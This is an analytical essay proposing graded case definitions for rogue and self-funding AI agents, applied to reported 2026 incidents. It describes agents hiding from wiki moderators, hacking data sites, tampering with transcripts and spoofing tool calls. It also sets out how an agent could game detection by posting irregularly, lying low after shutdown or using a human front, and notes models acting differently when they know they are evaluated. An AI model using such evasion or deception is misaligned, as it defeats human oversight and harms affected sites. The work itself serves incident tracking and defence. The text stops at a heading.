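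When a shutdown test isn't possible, an agent's financial accounts can help distinguish a self-funded agent from an abandoned one. An abandoned agent draws down a fixed balance or keeps charging its former owner, while a self-funded agent receives money from someone else. An agent that runs on a card its owner has forgotten stays at grade 1, because the owner can still cancel the card.

### Who holds the records

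Several organisations may each have part of the evidence:

| Holder | Records | What they can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting firms | Invoices, account names, logs of restarts and suspensions | Who rented the server, and whether the agent ran again after a fault or shutdown | Whether a person told the agent to restart |
| Payment firms and banks | Account holders and transfers | Whether a person controls the money, and where it came from | Whether the agent earned it |
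| Public ledgers | Dates, amounts and addresses of transactions | Income and spending over the 90 days | Who has the key, and whether a person approved the payments |
| Developers | Prompts, model use, saved files and shutdown orders | Which run continued from which, and what the operator tried to stop | Activity on another company's model |

Grade 4 for self-funding will usually require records from at least two of these holders. A ledger might show $900 arriving and $870 leaving each month, but the compiler would need the hosting firm's invoices to know that the $870 paid for the agent's computers. Someone would also have to establish that the income came from customers and not from the owner using a second wallet. If the compiler has only the ledger, the answer should be "unknown".

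Hosting firms are also in the best position to notice a copy being made. The possible signs listed by Air and colleagues include transfers of very large files (about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model), unusual GPU use and new model servers. These are routine at companies that work with AI, so they can prompt an inquiry but not prove grade 4. A hosting firm that suspects copying may also be reluctant to investigate a customer who pays on time.

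An agent running on stolen computing power has no hosting account of its own and may make no payments. The main records then belong to the owner of the hijacked server, who may not know about the hijacking.

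## Combining the criteria into three tiers

An investigator who has graded the evidence for autonomy, self-funding and persistence has to combine those grades into a single tier. The SARS tiers of 2003 mixed severity with certainty. A definition for agents would repeat that mistake if it called an agent suspected when it had paid one bill and confirmed when it had covered its costs for 90 days. An agent whose invoices proved that it had paid for its own server for a month would then stay below the confirmed tier only because it had not yet been running for 90 days.

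In the draft below, which is a new proposal, the condition is the same in every tier and only the evidence gets stronger.

### Symptoms, contacts and tests

The three kinds of evidence that doctors use for a disease each have a rough equivalent for agents:

| Evidence for a disease | Equivalent for an agent | Who can usually collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs, such as a rash | Observed behaviour, such as posts, commands, timing and replies to unexpected questions | Anyone who runs or visits the affected site |
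| An epidemiological link, such as living with a confirmed patient | A documented tie to a known case, such as passed credentials or a shared wallet | Site owners, hosting firms and volunteers |
| A laboratory test | Developer, hosting and payment records | The companies that hold them, and anyone they let in |

Of the criteria used for diseases, the laboratory test has the loosest equivalent for agents. One throat swab can settle whether a patient has measles, but to settle whether an agent is rogue, investigators need to know who gave the instructions, who paid for the computers and what happened after a shutdown attempt. Three different companies may hold that information.

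Links between agents also need a narrow definition. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced the agents from the German wiki to text-sharing sites and found more than 100 messages there about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. A shared task suggests a link, but two companies could be testing their agents on the same question. The article also describes a public log at Vanderbilt University that exposed agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key. Two agents using that key may never have been in contact, since anyone could have copied it from the log.

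The draft therefore accepts three kinds of link: notes, files or accounts that one agent left and another used; a credential that outsiders could not have obtained; and a wallet or hosting account that both agents controlled. A shared model, task or writing style can justify an investigation but does not count as a link.

### The draft definition of a self-sustaining rogue agent

Version 0.1, dated December 2026, has four criteria:

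1. Model choice: a language model chose the agent's actions.
2. No human direction: nobody was directing the agent.
3. Self-funding: the agent paid for its computing power with money that no owner had supplied, or took the computing power without permission.
4. Persistence: the agent acted again, without human help, after someone entitled to stop it had deliberately tried to.

The second criterion needs an amendment for this target. As written for autonomy in general, an agent fails it if its instructions called for the reported actions. But the first self-sustaining agent may well be one that somebody told to earn money and keep itself running. If that person later tries to stop it and can't, nobody controls it. Launch instructions therefore stop counting as human direction once the person who gave them can no longer stop or redirect the agent. That person's word isn't enough to establish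 the loss of control, because someone facing a lawsuit has a reason to claim it.

The table gives the minimum evidence for each tier. "Weak", "moderate" and "strong" are the grades from the autonomy criterion. A checkable sign is something a second person can look up, such as a transaction on a public ledger or an archived page.

| | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model choice | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
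| No human direction | May be unknown | Moderate | Strong |
| Self-funding | A checkable sign | A record from one holder, such as a hosting firm's invoices | Records showing who controlled the money, where it came from and what it paid for; or, for stolen computing power, the server owner's logs |
| Persistence | A checkable sign that the agent returned after a shutdown attempt or has a copy beyond its owner's control | A record of either | A dated record of the shutdown attempt, what it disabled, and how the same agent became active again |
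| How they combine | Model choice AND (self-funding OR persistence); OR weak evidence of model choice AND a link to a probable or confirmed case | All four; OR model choice AND no human direction AND (self-funding OR persistence) AND a link to a confirmed case | All four AND a check by an independent examiner |

The definition requires grade 3 for both self-funding and persistence under the earlier grading schemes. Grade 4 for self-funding, which takes 90 days to establish, goes in the record but isn't required. A working copy that the owner cannot switch off is grade 4 for persistence. If nobody has yet tried to stop that copy, its existence is good evidence that it would keep running if somebody did. That is enough for a probable case but not a confirmed one, because an attempt to stop it might succeed.

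A link to a confirmed case can't confirm another case, as it can in the measles definition. A person who catches measles from a confirmed patient has the same disease, but an agent that picks up another agent's stolen password doesn't become able to pay for its own server as a result. The link does make a case more likely, so it can substitute for one missing criterion in the probable tier. No case can qualify this way yet because none has been confirmed.

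The suspected tier is loose, but it requires evidence beyond the agent's own word, so the email that Schneier received from a self-described autonomous agent would stay in a register of open sightings, like the one WHO wanted for Ebola alerts. The security company Enkrypt AI has a similar rule for its *Agent Incident* registry. It quarantines unverifiable leads, and every record needs a source that the company has retrieved and a sentence quoted from it.

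### An invented case

Suppose a customer complains to a hosting firm about an account that sells cheap translations. The account answers odd questions sensibly, which is moderate evidence of model choice. A public ledger shows that clients pay the account and that it pays for hosting. Those two facts make the account a suspected case.

Over the next ten days the account posts at the same minute of every hour, day and night, which is moderate evidence that nobody is directing it. The hosting firm's invoices match the ledger. The firm suspends the account, and four days later an account with the same private signing key appears at a second firm and finishes a job the first account had left half done. All four criteria now have enough evidence for a probable case.

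A person could still have opened the second account or sent the "clients'" payments from a second wallet. Suppose investigators obtain a copy of the second server's disk. If the agent's files show that it opened the account itself, payment records show that the clients are real, and an independent examiner agrees, the case becomes confirmed. If the disk instead contains daily messages from a person telling the agent which jobs to take, the compiler discards the report.

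### Missing evidence and discarded reports

An answer of "unknown" counts as neither yes nor no, so missing records can't move a case up a tier or be grounds for discarding a report. In March 2020, some COVID-19 cases could move up a tier because records were missing.

The entry should also give the reason for each "unknown". In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) distinguish facts unavailable to the person reporting from facts that nobody can recover, perhaps because someone destroyed the logs. They expect some gaps even where the law requires companies to report. The draft uses four reasons: nobody has asked for the record, the holder refused, the holder deleted it, or it never existed. Readers can then tell a case still under investigation from one that a company is blocking.

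Grading each criterion separately has a precedent in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, introduced two confidence labels for it. "Known" means the annotator is nearly certain of a classification, and "potential" means it is more likely than average to be relevant. The annotator links each classification to a passage in the incident reports and explains the choice. In their first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". Editors can later upgrade or downgrade a label, just as a compiler can change a case's tier.

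Those labels apply to statements about a system's goals, methods and technical failures, not to whether the incident happened as reported. For that, the AI Incident Database relies on wording. Its *DSEWiki* page, about the German wiki, describes agents "apparently linked" to OpenAI that "reportedly" made backup pages. Careful readers will notice these hedges, but they can't tally them across entries as they could with labels.

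A compiler may discard a report of a self-sustaining rogue agent on any of these grounds:

- A person or an ordinary script chose the actions.
- Someone who could still stop the agent was directing it.
- An owner was supplying the money or the computers.
- The first deliberate attempt to stop the agent worked, and it stayed quiet for the full waiting period.
- The evidence turned out to be fabricated.

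Each ground requires evidence as strong as the confirmed tier does, so a developer's bare denial is not enough. If a company searches its logs and finds nothing, the result applies only to the models, accounts and dates it searched, much as a negative Ebola test on blood drawn too early doesn't rule out infection. A report that fails this definition may still meet the one for unauthorised agent activity, so the compiler should check it against both before discarding it.

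### The draft definition of unauthorised agent activity

The parallel definition is shorter because it doesn't require self-funding or persistence. It applies when an AI agent has acted outside the limits set by its developer or operator, without orders from a person, on computers that the developer or operator controls and pays for.

| Tier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Moderate evidence of model choice AND a checkable sign that the action was out of bounds, such as an objection from the site's owner |
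| Probable | The suspected criteria AND (moderate evidence that nobody directed the action OR a link to a confirmed case) |
| Confirmed | The developer or operator states, on the basis of its records, that its agent acted outside its limits and without orders; AND (an independent examiner has checked those records OR the affected party's logs or public traces match the company's account) |
| Discarded | A person ordered the action; OR a person or script carried it out; OR everyone with a right to refuse had permitted it |

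The last row reflects the rule that an operator's silence about other people's systems is not permission.

Confirmation is easier here than for a self-sustaining agent because a company rarely gains by admitting to something its agents didn't do. But it may gain by understating how much they did. An admission that matches outside evidence therefore confirms that the event happened, but the numbers of agents, actions and victims stay provisional until an examiner has seen the records.

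An agent could begin with unauthorised activity on its developer's computers and later escape to servers of its own. The case stays in the total for unauthorised activity until it reaches at least the probable tier for a self-sustaining agent. It then moves to the total for self-sustaining agents and keeps its case number. Otherwise, a weak suspicion of escape could remove a confirmed case from the total for unauthorised activity.

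### Which records to keep

An examiner cannot confirm a case from logs that a company has deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that would help investigators find the cause of an incident, and separates those that belong in an incident report from those a company should keep and hand over on request. The first four rows below adapt that list to the draft's criteria. The last two rows are additions, because an agent's activity log may not show who paid for its server or who tried to shut it down.

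| Record | Mainly bears on | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Human direction | Redacted extracts | Full text, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| Reasoning traces and actions | Model choice | Redacted extracts | Full text, including logs from the harness |
| Model and system version | Model choice | The exact version | Change logs and system documentation |
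| Tools | The agent's limits | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed | Each use, any errors, and whose credentials gave the agent access |
| Payments and hosting | Self-funding | Whether a person controlled the money | Invoices, transfers and account holders |
| Shutdown orders | Persistence | The date and the result | What the operator tried to disable, and any later activity |

An agent's inputs are better evidence of whether a human directed it than its written reasoning is. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A reasoning trace with no mention of a human is therefore weaker evidence that the agent acted without human direction than a complete log with no human messages.

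How long to keep the records is a harder question. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing at all. Willison dates the wiki agents' first test edits to May 11 and their last flurry to July 1–2. The researchers who exposed them found the activity in late August, Reuters reports. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no logs left by then. (OpenAI may well keep records of its own test runs for longer than it keeps customers' data.)

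Under the draft, developers would keep full logs for 180 days whenever an agent can reach the open internet or spend money. If a report names a developer, it would keep the logs until the case closes. The 180 days is a convention that leaves some margin over the delay in the wiki case. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when agents have accounts for making purchases. Longer retention requires more storage and reduces privacy, since the logs may contain customers' medical questions, passwords and business plans, and a thief could steal six months of them instead of one. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping timestamps, account identifiers and payment records for the full period but deleting the text of ordinary sessions sooner. In cases discovered late, however, they would then have lost much of the evidence of whether a human directed the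 agent.

### Who may confirm a case

A developer may lose customers or face lawsuits if its records confirm a case, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, later said the company had refused to answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before it became public.

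OpenAI answered that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack, and that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. There was also no clear rule for it to break. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category well. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports that OpenAI itself wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. An unreported case affects the count in the same way whether the company concealed it or had no duty to report it.

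The draft's remedy is an independent examiner who did not build, run or host the agent, can choose which records to see, and is free to publish the tier without the company's approval. The company may redact its customers' details and trade secrets, but the examiner has to say whether the redactions affect the result.

An examiner only has to answer the draft's questions, which is much less work than explaining why an event happened. IST stresses that METR's review of the Hugging Face attack covered a specific set of questions and was not a comprehensive investigation of root causes. A review that narrow would be a poor basis for redesigning an AI system, but it could be enough to assign a tier.

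An examiner should also compare the developer's logs with records that the agent could not alter. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 incidents, collected for a risk report covering February and March 2026, in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. Five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but none involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing evidence from its logs. By July it was less safe to assume that agents would leave their logs intact. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) describes how agents researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts and successfully spoofed tool calls, the log entries that record an agent using a tool. Invoices and network logs from another company are therefore worth having even when the developer is honest.

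Independent confirmation is difficult and slow. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and sensitive records are hard to share securely. Some cases that a developer knows to be real will stay in the probable tier for months because no examiner is free. A company can also block confirmation by refusing access. A refusal isn't evidence about the agent, so the compiler can't promote the case because of it, but can publish "records refused" next to the case. Only a legal duty could compel access. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, which at least prevents evidence from disappearing while access is disputed.

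### No reference test

There are no known cases of self-sustaining rogue agents, so researchers can't check the tiers the way they would check a new measles test, on people who certainly have measles and people who certainly don't. Even an honest examiner with complete records may choose the wrong tier, and there is no better test that would reveal the mistake.

One substitute is a panel of experts who grade the same evidence separately and then settle their differences. An MIT research group did this with two reviewers and ten entries from the AI Incident Database, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used the agreed answers as its benchmark for AI classifiers. Before the reviewers talked, their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, and severity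 may be harder to judge than whether an invoice exists. Still, a consensus can hide a lot of initial disagreement, so the entry should state how the panel members voted before their discussion.

The other substitute is to stage a case. Researchers could run an agent on an isolated network with imitation banks and hosting firms, let it earn money and survive a shutdown, and give investigators only the records they would have in real life. They could include supervised trading programs and abandoned agents as non-cases. This would test whether the rules work on the kinds of agent the researchers had thought of, but a real agent might support itself in some other way. The test would also be expensive.

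### Agents that can read the criteria

Unlike the measles virus, an AI agent with web access can read the case definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models' reasoning often showed awareness that they were being evaluated. The models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of it. An agent trying to avoid being counted as a case could similarly change its behaviour in response to a published definition.

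The agent could game the rules by posting at irregular times, which would remove one of the few public signs that nobody is directing it. It could also stay quiet for 31 days after a shutdown attempt so that the compiler would close the case, or pay a person to hold its bank account and pose as its owner. A developer that wanted to avoid confirmed cases could delete its logs as early as the law allowed, so the draft records deletion as a reason for missing evidence.

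The best protection against evasion is to base the probable and confirmed tiers on things an agent can't avoid doing. An agent can change when it posts, but it has to run on a computer that somebody pays for or that it has taken from somebody. Criteria based on hosting and payment records are therefore harder to evade than criteria based on behaviour on a website. However, few outsiders can see those records, so relying on them leaves more cases in the suspected tier.

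A compiler could also publish the criteria but not the detection methods, such as the patterns of file transfers that hosting firms search for. Outsiders then couldn't check why one report came to light and another didn't, and compilers in two countries may be looking for different things. Publishing each set of methods once it is out of use would let others check the work. The tier rules have to stay public, because outsiders need to be able to apply the definition for counts to be comparable.

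### Severity on its own scale

Existing scales for loss of control mostly rate how bad or how widespread a problem is, and some mix that with how sure anyone is. The warning levels proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at IST, are an example:

| Level | Shortened description | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control anywhere | Frequency |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Where the evidence comes from |
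| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour | Frequency and certainty |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real deployments, or two or more warning signs in one system | Frequency and type of behaviour |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Frequency, type of behaviour and harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale | Harm and controllability |

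The levels are meant to help officials judge the overall risk and decide how to respond. A mixture may be reasonable for that, but it works badly for single cases. In August, IST assessed three sets of incidents, including one in which an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. IST matched that case to three warning signs: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The schema lists two or more signs in one system under Level 3, and three or more in a single case under Level 4, yet IST put the incidents at Level 2. Level 2 and a higher level are both defensible, because the schema joins its conditions with semicolons and "and/or", and a reader can't tell which are compulsory.

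*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, divides loss of control into three degrees by severity and ease of containment, but doesn't grade certainty. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. In its summary of the playbook, Apollo argues that laws should treat the degrees differently, because conflating them risks both overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

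To arrive at these degrees, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They placed each one on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 million scores about 41. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores about 62. That figure comes from a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. The boundaries are approximate.

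The graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on a diagonal line. The graph therefore cannot show an agent that is very hard to stop but does little damage, such as the hypothetical translator that pays its own rent. That agent could be a confirmed case under the draft definition and still rank only as a deviation by cost.

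The scale is also too coarse for the events of 2026. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, while every publicly known incident so far seems to belong in the lowest degree. A column that reads "deviation" in every row tells nobody which case did more harm. (The highest degree will never appear in the column, as there would be nobody left to fill it in.)

The draft therefore records Apollo's degree alongside an estimate of the loss, the number of people or organisations affected, and the time taken to contain the agent. It also takes a yes-or-no flag for harm from Enkrypt AI, whose registry counts harm only if a real party suffered real consequences. The registry lists a researcher's demonstration that an agent could cause harm without the flag.

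The harm estimate needs its own confidence rating, because someone compiling incidents can be certain that an agent broke into a company but have little idea how much harm it did. The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) rates each incident's severity and separately rates whether the reports contained enough information to classify it. In spot checks, the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents.

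Multiplying certainty by severity to get a single score would be a mistake, because cases with the same score can need different responses. A 10% chance that an agent has taken $10 million from a hospital and a confirmed theft of $1 million both mean an expected loss of $1 million. The hospital needs someone to find out today whether the report is true, while the victim of the confirmed theft needs help recovering its money.

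## Grading the incidents of 2026 with the draft

Real incidents are harder to grade than invented ones, for which a writer can supply whatever records the rules call for. The evidence about real agents in 2026 came out in pieces, from volunteers, reporters, companies and a prime minister, often months after the agents had stopped. The grades below apply version 0.1 of the draft to what people knew on each date.

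### DseWiki from June to September

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade when AI agents began posting lists of links there on May 24. A human moderator noticed the spam and deleted it on June 2. If the moderator had reported it that day, the report would have stayed an open sighting. The deletions showed that the posts were unwanted, but an ordinary spam script can post links, so nothing yet pointed to a language model.

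Better evidence appeared on June 19. Activity had jumped three days earlier, and Willison puts it at about 13,000 edits in a week. By then the agents were writing messages to one another. One noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. A spam script would not have done that, and under the draft such adaptive behaviour is moderate evidence that a model was choosing the actions. Together with the moderator's deletions, it is enough for a suspected case of unauthorised agent activity, although nobody reported one.

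The agents stopped posting on June 22, apart from a short burst of edits on July 1–2. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They published a report with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on September 4, covering about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki.

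By then there was strong evidence that a model had written the posts. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers recognised the agents partly by their superhuman speed. The speed rules out a person typing, and the reaction to the deletions rules out an ordinary script. Each is only moderate evidence by itself, but together they make both explanations unlikely.

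It was harder to tell whose agents they were. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names. This isn't the number of agents, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. About half of the names suggested OpenAI ("OpenAIResearcher", for example), but a self-given name doesn't establish who ran the agent. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, as do many other companies.

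The best clue was that internet addresses related to OpenAI had visited the wiki. They first appeared in its logs on June 21, a day before the edits stopped, and 33 of them visited on June 26. Staff at an AI company have few reasons to read a little-used German wiki unless they think their own agents have been there.

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's reasoning traces, instructions or account records. They didn't know whether the agents' task was part of training or a test, and they had to infer that OpenAI let the agents read the web but not write to it. Ars Technica thought the exercise was probably a test of hacking ability, whereas the report describes timed questions that the agents had to answer by looking up data. A grader needs to know which it was, because in a hacking test someone might have ordered the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki.

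To become probable on September 4, the case needed either a link to a confirmed case or moderate evidence that nobody had directed the agents. The Hugging Face intrusion was a confirmed case by then, but the researchers thought the two groups of agents were separate, so there was no link. There was, however, evidence from June, when the agents stopped trading answers on the wiki a day after OpenAI staff looked at the pages. If OpenAI had ordered the trading, it would have had little reason to stop it then. That inference is only partly reliable, since the run may have ended on schedule, but partly reliable evidence is enough for a moderate grade, so the case was probable.

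OpenAI said that day that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported the company's admission on September 5 that its agents had taken over wiki sites as makeshift message boards. The public messages match that account, so the case became confirmed. The number of agents remains provisional because no independent examiner had checked OpenAI's records of the incident. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company had excluded the incident from what METR and Redwood could investigate.

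| Date | New evidence | Tier it supports |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | The moderator deletes lists of links | None (open sighting) |
| June 19 | An agent adapts to the deletions | Suspected |
| September 4 | Researchers publish the messages and trace visits to OpenAI | Probable |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges that the agents were its own | Confirmed |

If OpenAI's staff understood what they were reading on June 21, the company could have confirmed the case 76 days earlier.

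### The further sites

Within five days of the report, investigators had published different counts of other sites that the agents had used. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, had found at least 10 sites, Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord, had found at least 14, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had found 18, and Von Arx's group had found 23. Many sites appear on several lists.

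These are counts of sites, but the draft counts operations. If the agents on a chemistry wiki were in contact with those on DseWiki, the chemistry wiki is another site in the existing entry, not a new case. The investigators looked for such connections by checking for identical strings of data, similar usernames, reused phrases, and questions about the same obscure statistics.

A long, arbitrary string that appears on two sites within days can be a good link between them, because some agent probably carried it from one to the other. The draft also accepts notes that one agent left and another used as links. A match after September 4 is weaker evidence, because anyone could have copied the string from the researchers' published data.

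Shared phrases and names are much weaker evidence of a link. Copies of one model tend to write alike even if they have never been in contact, so a shared phrase may identify the model without showing that two groups of agents are connected. Names can also match by chance. If all 3,700 names on DseWiki ended in different five-digit numbers, those numbers would cover 3.7% of the 100,000 possible ones. A volunteer who checked 200 unrelated accounts with such numbers would then find about seven accidental matches. A match on a whole unusual name would be more convincing, but it still would not establish a link.

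The way volunteers searched makes this worse. Axios describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of Swarmchasers, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. Every page this kind of search finds will resemble DseWiki, because the search selects for resemblance. The volunteer needs other evidence, such as a server log, before concluding that a page is connected to DseWiki.

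Server logs provided the best evidence linking FractalWiki to the DseWiki case. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (H-J, 2026) describes a burst of automated scans of a United Nations trade statistics site on June 6. Forty minutes after the second scan, a FractalWiki account created a page listing the exact web addresses that the scans had used. The page's author and others making related edits and searches had used 54 Azure IP addresses, 45 of which had also been used to edit DseWiki. Cloud companies move IP addresses between customers, so one match would be weak evidence, but 45 out of 54 is hard to explain unless the agents shared a hosting account. The draft accepts a shared hosting account as a link, so FractalWiki belongs to the DseWiki case.

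The scans need a separate entry for now. H-J reports that OpenAI's agents were highly likely to be responsible for the roughly 16,500 scans between April 13 and June 19, but could not establish that they were the same agents as those on the wikis. The agents kept changing their approach when the site blocked them, and the list on FractalWiki ties them to a confirmed case. The scans are therefore a probable case, which would be merged with the DseWiki case if OpenAI's records showed that the agents were in contact.

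Most of the other finds have much less evidence behind them. One of the larger ones is a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another. That is reasonable evidence that a model was choosing the actions. But anyone may edit a wiki, and the teacher did not answer Reuters, so there is no objection to show that the edits were not allowed. The edits broke OpenAI's ban on posting only if the agents were OpenAI's, which is what the grader is trying to find out. Without a matching string or address, even this site is an open sighting.

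The same goes for the pages with a handful of posts and no known operator, which make up most of what Swarmchasers found. A compiler should keep them in the register of sightings and try to get the logs. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, may be able to settle several of these cases.

### Similar tactics, different agents

The rule on links is strict, and probably too strict in at least one instance. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and their collaborators searched the records of the public scanning service through which agents had reached the UN site. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to hack three data providers through the service: the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25–26, the statistics site Data USA on May 28, and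 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20–21. The agents were trying to look up ordinary data and turned to hacking when that failed. None of the recorded attempts appears to have succeeded.

Cable and colleagues tie the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the DseWiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. Similar traffic on the scanning service also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. None of this counts as a link under the draft, so all three attempts would have started as suspected cases. However, around the day the findings came out, OpenAI acknowledged its part in intrusions into Australian government websites, which suggests the researchers were right about the Australian institute.

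A discovery three weeks later shows the danger of a looser rule. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used the same scanning service to look up facts about places in China. Between September 28 and October 8, these agents made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, and tried to get past its protections when it blocked them. They ran on the cloud platform of Tencent, another Chinese company. A compiler who accepted shared tactics as a link would have added these agents to OpenAI's case. Some of them called themselves Claude, which the researchers think was probably a mistake, so a compiler who trusted names would have blamed Anthropic.

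Eicher and colleagues also exchanged messages with the agents while they were running. One replied that it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking a fact about a scenic spot. The reply is moderate evidence of model choice, but it does not establish what the operator had allowed. On this evidence the fleet is a suspected case. Assuming a single operator, it counts as one case because the agents had the same kind of task and acted on the same outside service, even though the researchers found no sign of coordination.

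### Anthropic's four incidents

The first evidence of Anthropic's incidents came from the company's own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins on July 30, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on September 9. The fourth had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built all four misconfigured tests.

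Anthropic's transcripts are strong evidence that a model chose the actions and that nobody directed it to attack real organisations. The confirmed tier also requires independent corroboration. By September 9, Anthropic had notified the affected parties and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. On the evidence at that date, all four incidents are probable cases. They would become confirmed if METR's findings or the victims' logs support Anthropic's account. One might be easier to confirm because Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which should have its own records.

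The draft gives the DseWiki case a higher tier than Anthropic's voluntary disclosures, even though outsiders had to uncover it, because its evidence is public. Anyone who doubts OpenAI's admission can read the messages on DseWiki. Readers of Anthropic's posts have to rely on the company's description of transcripts they can't see.

The fourth incident also shows how much a negative search can miss. Anthropic's first scan left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The company noticed in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". Four is a minimum for Anthropic under the draft, which sets no minimum severity and would count even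 a run in which Claude entered an outside system and did nothing there.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the UK AI Security Institute's incident separately, and the incident would also need its own entry under the draft.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On September 23, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. One of the targets was a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an agent breached the portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

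A victim's statement normally helps to confirm a case, but Albanese's may add little. If he was repeating what OpenAI had told his government, the two statements amount to one source. The scanning records that Cable and colleagues published that day came from neither OpenAI nor the Australian government. They include attempts to hack an Australian government health site in June, which the researchers think probably overlap with the events Albanese announced.

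That is just enough for a confirmed case of unauthorised agent activity against Australian government sites. The break-in at the Medicare portal remains a provisional detail, because the public records show only failed attempts, on a site that may not be the portal. Matching government logs would confirm the break-in. Damage goes in a separate column, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

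### Why none of these agents was self-sustaining

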